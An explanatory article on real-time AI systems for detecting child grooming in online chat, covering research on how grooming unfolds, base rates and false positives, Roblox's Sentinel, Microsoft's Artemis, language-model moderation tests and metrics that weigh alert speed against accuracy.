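# Real-time AI monitoring for child grooming: alerts, moderator workload and the cost of false positives

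## Grooming, monitoring systems and the two kinds of error

In online grooming, an adult builds trust with a child over the internet in order to sexually abuse or exploit the child. EU law calls this solicitation of children. Much of it happens in writing, in the chat functions of games, social networks and messaging apps. Some companies that run these services now use software that scans messages as users send them and looks for early signs of grooming. When it finds enough signs, the software raises an alert for a human moderator to review the user or conversation.

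Such a system can fail by missing an adult who is grooming a child or by raising an alert about people who aren't grooming anyone. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and most of the design questions in this field stem from this trade-off.

### How grooming unfolds

Researchers who build detectors often start from luring communication theory, which predates most of today's platforms. Ellevold, Rogers and colleagues (2007) proposed it in *Entrapping the Innocent*, based on existing literature about child sexual abuse, to explain how offenders use talk to draw a child into an abusive relationship. (Later papers often call it Olson's theory, after another of its authors.) In the theory, the offender first gains access to a child and then begins the "cycle of entrapment". Campbell (2009) explains in *False faces and broken lives* that the core of this cycle is deceptive trust,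 in which the child comes to rely on someone whose friendliness has a hidden purpose.

Cano, Fernandez and Alani (2014), in *Detecting Child Grooming Behaviour Patterns on Social Media*, applied the theory to chat logs using three stages. During deceptive trust development, the adult and the child exchange personal information such as their ages, likes and dislikes, and past relationships. This creates common ground and lets the adult learn who else the child can turn to. In the next stage, which the theory confusingly also calls "grooming", the adult introduces sexual subjects, while the child grows more dependent on the adult and more distant from friends and family. In the approach stage, the adult tries to arrange a meeting in person.

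Real conversations are less orderly than this. The psychologist Rachel O'Connell proposed a rival model with more stages, running from friendship through risk assessment to sexual contact, but she allowed that the stages might not come in sequence, as *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) notes. Black, Wollis and colleagues tested her order in *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders* (2015). They divided the transcripts of 44 convicted men into five equal parts by word count and checked whether the vocabulary of each stage peaked where the model said it should. Mostly it did not. Friendship words were spread evenly throughout. Words linked to assessing the risk of discovery, which the model places in the middle, were most common in the first two fifths. Only the language of exclusivity appeared roughly where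 the model places it, in the third and fourth fifths. The researchers also read the transcripts for particular tactics, and found that 32 of the 39 men who used flattery, and 18 of the 29 who raised sex by way of past relationships, had done so within the first fifth.

These men were talking to adult volunteers who posed as 12- to 15-year-olds and played along once the conversation turned sexual. A real child might slow the process down or end it. The sample also includes only offenders who wanted to meet. Still, the finding that the stages overlap and arrive early suggests that a detector shouldn't wait for stage one to finish before it looks for stage two.

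The pace also varies widely. In the same 44 cases, contact lasted 8.75 days on average and ranged from one day to 47. Neuroscience News' *Algorithm Works to Silence Online Chatroom Sex Predators* describes chats aimed at a meeting that went on for weeks or months. Sexual intent tends to appear much sooner. *The importance of human content moderators*, guidance from INHOPE, the international association of abuse hotlines, cites University of Gothenburg research in which 98% of groomers revealed their intentions within two days of first contact.

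### Why there is no fingerprint to match

Platforms can already reliably detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software computes a hash of each uploaded image or video, a short code that works as a digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes of known material. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains such a list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash, and by the end of 2025 the organisation was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Hash matching is useful because the same material keeps reappearing. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Hash matching will not find a newly made image, because its hash is not on the list.

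A grooming conversation has no earlier copy to compare it with, and many of its messages are harmless when read alone. MediaSmarts' *Online Sexual Predators* describes friendship forming as typically the longest phase, making up as much as 40% of the messages in a predatory conversation. INHOPE advises moderators to watch for users who disclose personal details to each other, but acknowledges that this alone is not a sign of criminal intent. Two teenagers who meet in a game and swap ages and hobbies may write much the same messages as an offender in his first hour of talking to a child.

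Grooming and benign contact differ in who is talking, what each person wants and where the conversation goes next. In *Toward Integrated Solutions*, a systematic review of the field, An, Silva and colleagues (2025) conclude that early grooming is hard to tell from benign contact without analysing its context and how it develops over time. They also criticise computer scientists for often reducing the problem to sorting finished conversations into two categories. A live system has a harder task because it must infer an adult's purpose while the conversation is still going on.

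### From message to report

Most monitoring systems work the same way. Software processes each new message, usually with some earlier ones, and computes a risk score for the conversation or the user. Roblox's Sentinel is one example. If the score crosses a threshold set by the operator, the system adds an alert to a queue. A moderator opens the alert, reads some of the exchange and decides whether to close the case, keep watching, restrict or ban an account, or report it to the authorities. If the score never crosses the threshold, no moderator reviews the conversation unless somebody complains.

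Companies in the United States send their reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes cases to the police. Federal law requires companies to report suspected CSAM, child sex trafficking or online enticement once they become aware of it.

Monitoring requires access to messages, and the relevant ones tend to be private. Leger's *Online Sexual Abuse Among Canadian Teens*, a 2025 survey of 1,279 teenagers who had experienced online sexual victimisation, found that 86% had been harmed in private messaging spaces. If a service uses end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read those messages on its servers.

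The case for real-time monitoring rests on the timings above. If contact lasts about nine days on average and sexual intent usually shows within two, a review at the end of the month will mostly find abuse that has already happened. Financial sextortion can move even faster. An offender persuades a child, most often a teenage boy, to send a sexual image and then, according to NCMEC, immediately starts demanding money. To be useful, an alert has to come before the child sends the image, and there may be very few messages before then.

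Many platforms instead wait for children to complain. The best recent evidence on how well that works is *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey by Thorn, an American non-profit that builds child-protection software. Among minors who had had a sexual interaction online, 75% blocked the other person and 53% reported them to the platform. Blocking protects that child, but the offender's account can still contact others. A 14-year-old boy told the researchers that reporting someone makes you a snitch, and a 17-year-old girl said that sometimes nothing comes of it. One in five had turned to no one for support. Of those, 45% gave embarrassment and fear of judgment as a reason, 28 percentage points more than in 2020, though the figure is rough because the group numbered fewer than 100.

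The 53% reporting rate probably overstates how well user reports catch grooming early. The survey question covered any unwelcome sexual message, including crude approaches from strangers that a child recognises at once. A child in the trust-building stage believes they have made a friend and has nothing to report. When a child does complain, the moderator may see only the last step. Safer by Thorn's *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026) reports the point, made at a webinar, that sexualised contact can develop along a pathway and then "appear as one single isolated violation".

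### How common it is

NCMEC received 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, the latest full year, and 1.4 million of them concerned online enticement. That category covers communicating online with someone believed to be a child, with the intent to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. It is wider than grooming in the ordinary sense. It includes more than 80,000 reports of sextortion, of which NCMEC (2026) classed over 50,000 as financially motivated, and many of those involve little trust-building. In just over 800 of the enticement reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child.

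The enticement figure rose by 158% in a year, but grooming did not necessarily rise by as much. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required companies to report enticement and child trafficking, as they already had to report CSAM. Platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes directly to the Act. The totals also depend on which companies look for abuse. Just over 300 companies filed any report in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the industry's reports. A report may also duplicate another or turn out to be mistaken. Victims themselves filed about 5,700 reports.

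The only indications for 2026 are partial and come from elsewhere. In Britain, IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* reported that sextortion cases sent to Report Remove, a service for young people whose sexual images may be circulating, had already passed the 2025 total, and that 95% involved boys.

Surveys count children instead of reports. Thorn surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025 and found that 27% had ever had an online sexual interaction. This meant that someone had sent them sexual messages or nude images, asked them for such images, or pressed them to appear on camera. Overall, 22% had had such an interaction with someone they believed was an adult, including 28% of teenagers and 14% of 9- to 12-year-olds. The 22% doesn't measure grooming either, because it includes children who received only one unwanted message, and it relies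 on children's own judgment of the other person's age. Thorn recruited the children through their parents from an opt-in panel, which may leave out those in the most difficult homes.

The overall share was 8 percentage points lower than in Thorn's survey from the year before, while enticement reports to NCMEC more than doubled. The survey used an opt-in panel, so the drop doesn't prove that children became safer in 2025. But the contrast is another reason to treat the CyberTipline total as a measure of reporting rather than prevalence.

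### Counting the errors

Neither source gives the most important number for a monitoring system, the base rate, which is the share of monitored conversations that involve grooming. A platform with millions of ordinary chats a day may have a base rate far below 1% even if a fifth of its young users have at some time met an adult who behaved badly. The table below uses invented counts for 100,000 conversations, of which 100 involve grooming.

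| | Grooming | Not grooming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,079 |
| No alert | 20 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate here is 100 in 100,000 conversations, or 0.1%. Recall, the share of grooming conversations that trigger an alert, is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations that trigger an alert, is 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 of 1,079, or about 7%, because innocent conversations far outnumber grooming ones.

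People often confuse the last two measures. The 1% false-positive rate that a vendor advertises describes how often the system flags innocent users. Precision describes how many of the alerts in a moderator's queue are correct, and in this example about 13 in every 14 are false. Plain accuracy, the share of all conversations that the system classifies correctly, is close to useless here because this system scores 99.0%, while one that never raised an alert would score 99.9%.

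Of the four cells, moderators see the two in the top row, since those cases reach them, but nobody routinely reviews the bottom row. A platform therefore learns of its false negatives mainly when a child, a parent or the police come forward. It can know its precision fairly well while having only a vague idea of its recall.

A false positive in the table is a false alert, meaning that the system has flagged a conversation that is not grooming for a moderator to review. Even if the moderator closes the case within a minute, the alert has used staff time and a stranger has read a private exchange. A wrongful action is much more serious. It is a ban, a report to the authorities or another measure taken against an innocent person after a false alert. If the moderators in this example correctly close 989 of the 999 false alerts and ban the users in the other ten, there are ten wrongful actions.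 If the platform had let the software ban people automatically at the same threshold, all 999 false alerts would have led to wrongful actions, even though the detector was the same.

Moderators can also dismiss correct alerts by mistake. If they dismiss eight of the 80, recall at the alert stage is still 80%, but only 72 of the 100 children get any help from the system.

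## Turning messages into a risk score

Before a moderator sees anything, software has to turn a stream of short, mostly harmless messages into a score that rises when an adult may be grooming a child. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has published the method and code for its system, Sentinel, which makes it the easiest one to follow.

Sentinel has run on the platform since late 2024. Roblox says the platform carries about 6 billion chat messages a day. The software collects text chat in one-minute snapshots, scores each message, and combines the scores from a rolling window of each user's recent messages. Because the combined score is for the user, an adult who tries the same approach on several children builds up a single record.

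### Comparing messages with past cases

Sentinel first uses a neural network trained on large amounts of text to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they have no words in common. Geometrically, each embedding is an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these arrows, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

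cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products. Dividing by the arrows' lengths makes the answer depend only on their directions. The answer is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The software compares every new message with two collections of stored embeddings. The benign index holds chat from long-standing users with no record of safety violations. Roblox took it from its own platform so that it would cover players' slang. The violation index holds snippets of conversations in which moderators had confirmed a child-endangerment violation, and it had just 13,000 examples when Roblox described the system. (Roblox's announcement calls the benign collection the "positive" index, while the code uses "positive" for the violations.)

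An ordinary classifier needs many labelled examples of grooming, and few exist. An index can work with fewer, and analysts add to it as they decide new cases. Roblox updates the violation index continuously, according to The Republic's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators*. But the index contains only what moderators have already recognised. Roblox argues that the method generalises beyond its stored examples. That seems likely when a familiar approach is put in new words, but less likely when moderators have never identified the approach.

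Roblox's *Sentinel* scores a message by taking the logarithm of the ratio between its similarity to the violation examples and its similarity to the benign ones, so a message equally close to both scores zero. According to its documentation, a score above 0.1 means that a message is closer to the violation examples. The software also sets the score to zero when a message isn't clearly close to either set of examples, which keeps a lot of meaningless chatter out of the later steps.

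In Roblox's example, a greeting matches the benign index, and a question about where the other person is from matches the violation index. One message that matches the violation index isn't enough to send a user to human review.

### Why Sentinel uses skewness

The obvious way to combine a user's scores is to average them. But if an offender sends two worrying messages among dozens of friendly ones, the average stays low. Sentinel instead calculates skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is:

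skewness = average of (score − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out the scores are. Skewness is calculated from the cubed distances from the mean, because cubing preserves their signs and magnifies the large ones. If the scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, the cubes cancel out and the skewness is zero. If most scores are low and a few are far higher, the skewness is positive.

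Here are ten invented scores for each of two players.

| | Scores | Mean | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable player | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Suspicious player | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The sociable player asks everyone about themselves, so many of their messages lean slightly towards the violation examples. The suspicious player has two high scores, which raise the skewness but don't lift the mean above the sociable player's. Eight of the suspicious player's ten scores are 0.1 below their mean and two are 0.4 above it. The cubes of those distances are −0.001 and 0.064, and they average 0.012 over the ten messages. The standard deviation is 0.2, and its cube is 0.008, so the skewness is 0.012 divided by 0.008, or 1.5.

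If the sociable player sends 100 messages with the same mix of scores, 60 of them will be above 0.1. A system that counted suspicious messages would rate this player a serious risk, but their skewness would still be zero. If the suspicious player sends 90 more messages that score 0.1, also reaching 100, their mean drops to 0.11 but their skewness rises to 6.9, because the two high scores now stand out more. Roblox says it chose skewness because offenders mix harmful messages with harmless ones, and because people shouldn't look dangerous just for chatting a lot.

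Skewness doesn't fully protect innocent users. If an innocent user sends 99 messages that score 0.1 and one odd message that scores 0.6, their skewness is about 9.8, higher than the suspicious player's. Roblox says it also corrects for volume when it analyses skew, and this case shows why that is necessary. Skewness also fails when nearly everything a user writes is alarming. Eight scores of 0.6 and two of 0.1 give a skewness of −1.5, so the platform's other filters have to catch that user. The code also requires at least ten scores by default, which may be too many for a fast sextortion attempt.

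Roblox calls Sentinel a "high-recall candidate generator", meaning the company accepts some false alerts to miss fewer real cases. This is reasonable for a rare and very serious crime, but it shifts much of the burden to the review team, because human experts have to screen every suspicious case, according to InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids*.

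### What version 2.0 changed

Other companies can use the code, but they have to fill the indexes with examples from their own platforms. This is a problem for a small company that has confirmed few or no grooming cases. Version 2.0 deals with some of the other difficulties. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, worked with Roblox on the release and lists three changes.

Sentinel now comes in a Docker container, which bundles it with the software it depends on so that it runs the same way on different machines. Roblox and ROOST also added an evaluation harness. A team gives it groups of messages from users already known to be offenders or innocent, and it calculates precision, recall and the false-positive rate for different settings. These settings include alternatives to skewness, such as the average of a user's three highest scores or the highest score alone. Either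 alternative would catch a user whose messages are nearly all alarming.

The last change is that the software can now show which stored examples each message most resembled, and how closely. Reviewers see only the row numbers of those examples unless the platform also stores their text, which means keeping real snippets of child-endangerment conversations alongside the index.

When Sentinel loads an index, it keeps only a random sample of the benign examples, so the same message can get different scores from one load to the next unless the developer fixes the random seed. Roblox also warns that building an index by hand without scaling the embeddings to the same length will produce wrong similarities with no error message.

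### What embeddings miss

Roblox's method works only if the embeddings capture what makes a message risky. Bihani and Rayz (2025) tested this with three sentence-embedding models in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*. They trained the models to classify four-message stretches of grooming conversations as moderate, significant or severe risk, based on how many grooming strategies human annotators had found in them. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high.

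The models did well on moderate risk, with F1 scores from 0.83 to 0.90, but scored 0.26 to 0.49 on significant risk and 0.53 to 0.82 on severe risk. In many of the stretches of conversation that the models rated too low, offenders used indirect or coded wording and no explicit sexual language. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) found that predicted risk scores also varied most in the riskier contexts.

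All of these conversations involved grooming, so the results don't show how well embeddings separate grooming from ordinary chat. Sentinel also has advantages over the tested models, because it compares messages with examples from the same platform and looks at far more than four. But the errors are still worrying, because a method that relies on resemblance may give its lowest scores to the most careful offenders.

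The study also compared conversations with real victims, police officers and decoys (adults who posed as children). For significant risk, the models scored 0.39 to 0.43 on real victims' chats and 0.26 or 0.27 on decoy chats. Researchers often train detectors on decoy chats because real ones are hard to obtain, and these differences suggest that decoy chats are an imperfect substitute.

### Written rules and labelled messages

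Project Artemis, an earlier system, relied on explicit rules. Microsoft developed it with Roblox, Xbox, the messaging app Kik and The Meet Group, a dating-app company, after a hackathon in November 2018. Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes* describes software that checks a past conversation against a long list of phrase patterns and records whether each one appears. The software combines these results with the apparent ages of the two people, any sexual content and some account information, and looks for efforts to conceal the contact. It then produces a single probability for the whole conversation, and each company decides how high that probability must be before a moderator reviews the conversation.

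Written rules let a moderator see exactly which ones matched, but they find only the wording their author anticipated, and children's slang changes quickly. Sentinel's embeddings can match a new phrase with an old one of similar meaning, but it is harder to explain why the two matched.

Thorn's *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* (2023) describes a language model trained on grooming conversations, with a set of classifiers on top. The classifiers label individual messages with categories such as age, personal information or an attempt to arrange a meeting, and they also score the whole conversation, so moderators get more detail than one probability. In Thorn's illustration, only four of the conversation's seven messages have any label. Those labels all concern age or personal information, so a system that looked only for sexual language would have found nothing, but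 the conversation still gets a grooming risk of 90%.

Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) announced a "grooming" label for its commercial text classifier, with a confidence score for each message. Labels on single messages are easy to add to an existing moderation system, but they don't determine how many weak signals should add up to an alert, which Sentinel does using skewness.

### Language models that read the whole conversation

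A large language model can read an entire conversation and assess it against a written policy, without an index or a list of phrases. In an early test, Prosser and Edwards (2024) ran more than 6,000 interactions with language models and found no model clearly suitable for preventing grooming, partly because the models behaved inconsistently. *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, by the same researchers, tested whether six popular models produced false positives, the error that fills review queues, on real people's conversations that contained no grooming.

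Those models are now out of date, and newer results look much better, at least on the usual test data. Researchers at Uppsala University fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on PAN12, a public collection of chat logs from 2012. Their paper, *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming chat* (2025), reports an F1 score of 0.99 for identifying predatory authors.

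The same paper lists much older and simpler methods that scored 0.98 and 0.99 on PAN12, so the collection can no longer be used to tell a good detector from a better one. High scores on it also don't mean that grooming detection is almost solved, because the test differs from live use. The offenders were talking to decoys, and about 3% of the conversations include a groomer, which is probably far more than on a live platform. Researchers also commonly remove conversations in which either person sent fewer than seven messages, because these contain too little evidence. A live system has to score these short conversations too, and they may be its best chance to act early.

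*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test on real chat. The team recorded about 2 million messages from public servers in four Roblox games and divided them into blocks of 50. Two annotators labelled 2,000 of the blocks. Of the 1,967 in English, they judged 287 unsafe and 1,680 safe. "Unsafe" covered bullying, threats and swearing as well as grooming. The team then tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same task.

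| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4 | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 | 17.3% | 81.5% |

The team judged gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI, the best of the four. Its figures imply that it flagged roughly 640 blocks, about 440 of which were safe, for a false-positive rate of around 26%. Llama 4 found more of the unsafe blocks, but it also flagged so many safe ones that its precision was hardly better than the 14.6% expected from picking blocks at random.

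The team then ran gpt-oss-120b on the full collection and kept only the blocks it rated definitely unsafe. Human reviewers checked 80 blocks that the model had linked to grooming, agreeing with 54 and rejecting 26, a precision of about two thirds. The 80 weren't a simple random sample, and precision would probably have been lower for the model's less confident ratings.

A well-built system might beat these numbers. The models had only instructions and, in some runs, a few examples, with no training on Roblox's confirmed cases. Roblox's filters had already removed the most obvious violations from the chat. The team avoided commercial models to keep children's messages off outside servers, and stronger models now exist. However, the team chose its examples after studying the models' mistakes on the same labelled blocks, which may have slightly inflated the results.

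Performance on other kinds of abuse can be a poor guide to performance on grooming. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that GPT-4 has reached F1 scores above 0.75 on standard abuse benchmarks when given only a written definition. On the Roblox chat, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.44 even with examples. Developers train many language models to be cautious about harmful requests, which is a likely cause of false alerts. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports that such models, when used as classifiers, tend to flag harmless text that superficially resembles unsafe text.

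Ready-made safety classifiers have a different problem, because most are designed to monitor chatbots. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 17 sets of safety categories, including those behind Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. Child abuse appeared repeatedly as something a model must not write about or a user must not request. Among the definitions clear enough to classify, Egal and Taskin found none for harm that another person is doing to a child. A platform that wants to detect grooming therefore has to write its own definition and test it.

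The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. If a platform with 6 billion messages a day had a model reread the previous 50 messages whenever a new one arrived, the model would have to process about 300 billion messages a day. Reading each block of 50 once would take only about 120 million readings a day, but a worrying message might wait for 49 more before the model processed it. Smaller models make frequent checks more practical. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a compact model that reads each new message along with the 50 before it.

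Many platforms will probably do best by combining methods. ROOST describes organisations that pair fast, cheap models with slower ones that reason about a written policy. In grooming detection, embeddings could score every message, and a large language model could read only the high-scoring conversations before a moderator sees them. This would reduce running costs and false alerts. It wouldn't recover cases that the embeddings missed, so the first stage still needs high recall.

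### Signals outside the text

A platform can look for evidence of grooming in who contacts whom, as well as in what they write. Models that analyse language dominate the research because grooming interactions consist largely of text, according to the systematic review by An and colleagues. But an adult who starts private chats with dozens of children they have no connection to is behaving unusually, even if every message is polite. A popular game creator or a youth coach could show the same pattern, so it is a better reason to raise a risk score than to send an alert.

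An attempt to move the conversation to another app is also a useful signal, because the first platform can't monitor what happens next. Roblox has released a separate classifier that helps detect these attempts. It labels messages that ask for personal information as well as messages that share it, because a question such as "what school do you go to?" contains no personal information itself. Roblox finds that the classifier works best when given the surrounding conversation.

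Requests to move to another platform may be easier for software to detect than grooming. Reviewers in the Roblox chat study checked blocks of chat that the language model had flagged, and agreed with 37 out of 40 flags for these requests, compared with 54 out of 80 for grooming. But Kaushik and Hasan also found that such requests often come up in ordinary social conversation, for instance when players promote their video channels. The classifier can therefore correctly flag a request made by someone innocent.

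### When ages are unknown or false

An age gap is probably the most valuable signal, because the same words mean something different between two 14-year-olds than between a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old. Microsoft's Artemis accounts for this in its five levels of risk. It rates a plan to meet in person as an imminent risk if one person is known to be an adult and the other a child. If one or both ages are only inferred, the rating drops one level, to extreme risk. Artemis does not treat a plan between two children as a major concern in itself.

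The difference is larger for sexual conversation, which Microsoft classes as an extreme risk that warrants action when both ages are known. When both ages are inferred, the rating falls two levels and the conversation no longer counts as a major concern. If a child has pretended to be an adult, Microsoft rates the risk as low when the adult ends the sexual conversation on learning the truth, and extreme when the adult continues. To apply that rule, the system has to identify when the adult learned the child's age.

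False ages cause both missed grooming and false alerts. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old makes a dangerous conversation look like a chat between children. Microsoft puts adults who pose as children in its highest risk levels, but this helps only if the system detects the lie. Children lie as well, often to get around a minimum age. If a 15-year-old has registered as a 21-year-old, an innocent chat with a classmate looks like an adult talking to a child and may trigger an alert.

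A platform can estimate ages from what people write, but an adult posing as a child will try to write like one. Roblox requires facial age estimation from users who want to chat more freely with people they know. That makes a false birth date less useful, although facial estimates will be least reliable near the age boundaries that matter, such as between 17 and 18.

A platform also has to decide how much weight to give recorded ages. Suppose it scores only conversations between a registered adult and a registered child, and that these make up 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example and include 70 of the 100 grooming cases. With the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate, the system would raise 56 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Precision would rise from 7% to 36%, and moderators would have far less to read. But the system would miss 44 cases instead of 20, including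 all 30 in which the recorded ages didn't show an adult talking to a child. If the platform instead uses an age gap only to raise the score, it can still catch some of those 30, but it will also raise more false alerts.

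## Choosing the moment to raise an alert

After each new message, the software has to either raise an alert or keep watching, and a risk score alone doesn't determine which. Waiting provides more evidence but gives an offender more time with the child. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) defined this choice as a research task, and later teams have built on its definition.

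Under this definition, the system examines the first message of a chat, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At any step it may raise an alert, which ends the test and classifies the chat as grooming. It can classify the chat as harmless only after examining the last message without raising an alert.

People on a live platform can resume a conversation months after it stops, so no amount of harmless talk proves that it is safe. Vogt and colleagues argue that software should not classify a conversation as safe and stop checking it, as it can in some other early-warning problems, because grooming conversations often open harmlessly. Although the research test ends at the first alert, a platform should keep monitoring after a moderator dismisses one, because the moderator has judged only the messages sent so far.

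### Counting suspicious windows

Vogt and colleagues' system uses two tiers to decide when to raise an alert. In the first, a classifier built on the language model BERT labels the latest 50 messages as grooming or not grooming, and does so again each time a new message arrives. The second tier raises an alert if five of the last ten labels are "grooming".

The researchers call the required number "skepticism" and allow any value from 1 to 10. Suppose that in a grooming chat the classifier labels windows 3, 6, 8 and 9 positive, and then every window from 11 onwards. A system that requires three positives raises its alert at window 8, one that requires five at window 11, and one that requires eight at window 15. Now suppose that an innocent chat also produces positives at windows 3, 6, 8 and 9, perhaps because of a few jokes about dating, but none after that. Only the system that requires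 three raises a false alert.

In this example, going from three to eight delays the alert by seven messages. The delay would be only five messages if the classifier turned positive and stayed positive. Long delays occur when the labels keep switching between positive and negative, which is most likely in the subtle cases.

When Vogt and colleagues tested all ten settings on three versions of BERT, higher settings increased precision but reduced recall and delayed alerts. For two of the three versions, a score that combines accuracy and speed hardly changed between settings 3 and 7. Five is therefore a reasonable middle value, but a platform could go one or two steps higher or lower to suit its priorities.

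Requiring five positive windows out of ten filters out brief errors in the classifier's output but not persistent ones, so it protects less against false alarms than it seems to. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 messages, so ten windows cover only 59 messages. A single misleading message stays in the window for 50 steps. If it is alarming enough to turn each of those windows positive, the count reaches five after only five steps.

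### Scoring speed and accuracy together

To compare systems, researchers need to measure how early the alerts come as well as how often they are right. Warning latency is the number of messages exchanged before the alert. Vogt and colleagues combined it with F1 in a measure called latency-weighted F1, which other researchers had devised for detecting depression on social media. It starts with a penalty for each correct alert:

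penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

Here *l* is the warning latency, and *p* sets how quickly the penalty grows. An alert at the first message has a penalty of 0, because exp(0) is 1, which makes the fraction equal 1. As *l* increases, the penalty approaches 1.

The researcher sets *p* by choosing the message at which the penalty should reach 0.5. If that is message 101, exp(−100*p*) must equal 1/3, so *p* is ln(3)/100, or about 0.011. For an alert at message 41, exp(−40*p*) is about 0.644, so the penalty is 2/1.644 − 1, or about 0.22. For an alert at message 201, the penalty is 0.80.

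The other two steps are:

speed = 1 − median penalty of the correct alerts

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

If a system has an F1 of 0.80 and its median correct alert comes at message 41, its speed is 0.78 and its latency-weighted F1 is about 0.63.

The result depends heavily on *p*. By convention, the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, but in this research the median for grooming chats was 1,055 messages, which Vogt and colleagues considered "way too late". They chose message 90 instead, because the typical chat contained about 20 grooming messages by then. A system whose median alert came at message 90 would have a speed of 0.50 on their scale and 0.95 on the conventional one. Even their choice fits many chats badly, since the point at which a chat reached 20 grooming messages varied with a standard deviation of about 200 messages.

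The median hides slow alerts too. If 51 of a system's 100 correct alerts came at message 18 and the other 49 at message 1,000, its speed score would be the same as if all 100 had come at message 18. The formula also counts from the start of the chat rather than back from the harm. An alert at message 41 is useful if the offender asks for an image at message 60, but too late if he asked at message 30.

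The medium-sized BERT scored highest on this measure, at 0.81. Its median alert came after 18 messages, before the 50-message window had filled. A larger BERT had almost the same F1 (0.88 against 0.89) but scored only 0.67, largely because one of its three training runs produced a much slower system. A small version designed for phones scored 0.58.

A platform can also change the score at which a single window counts as positive. In *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning*, Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025) did this with a simpler classifier and the same two-tier rule. They raised the cut-off until the false-positive rate fell from 7% to 1%.

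| | Original cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 7% | 1% |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Speed | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

An operator who looked only at the bottom row would reject the higher cut-off, even though it removed most of the false alerts. An operator who looked only at F1 would accept it and might overlook that the system now missed 17% of grooming cases instead of 5%. The combined scores are useful for ranking research systems, but a platform needs to see the separate figures before it chooses a setting. (Chehbouni and colleagues picked the cut-off using the test data, so the rate would probably not be exactly 1% on new chats.)

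### Training on individual messages

Vogt and colleagues trained their classifier on segments of chat and counted every segment from a grooming conversation as grooming, even if it contained only small talk. Such a classifier can learn to treat small talk as suspicious. An and colleagues tried to fix this with SCoRL ("speed control reinforcement learning"), the compact model mentioned earlier.

SCoRL uses labels for individual messages. An existing collection of chats had labels based on luring communication theory for exchanging personal information, grooming in the theory's narrow sense, approaching the child, or none of these. An and colleagues counted the grooming and approach messages as risky and all the others as not risky.

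The team first trained the model to predict whether each message was risky, which produced a supervised version that could already raise alerts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. An alert at a risky message earned a reward equal to its speed, which is 1 minus the latency penalty. An alert at a message that wasn't risky lost the same amount. Continuing to watch earned nothing until the chat ended. If the chat ended without an alert, the reward was +1 for a normal chat and −1 for a grooming chat. The team had found that without enough reward for waiting, the system tended to raise alerts too soon in normal chats.

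Both the message labels and the sliding reward mattered. With a flat reward of +1 or −1 for each alert, SCoRL was faster but its precision was a third as high. Without the message labels, the system trained by reinforcement learning typically raised its alert at the first message.

The team tested SCoRL on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. Its precision was 0.475, against 0.047 for the best version of the earlier two-tier system. Its recall was slightly lower, at 0.983 against 1.000, and it was slower, with a speed score of 0.569 against 0.688.

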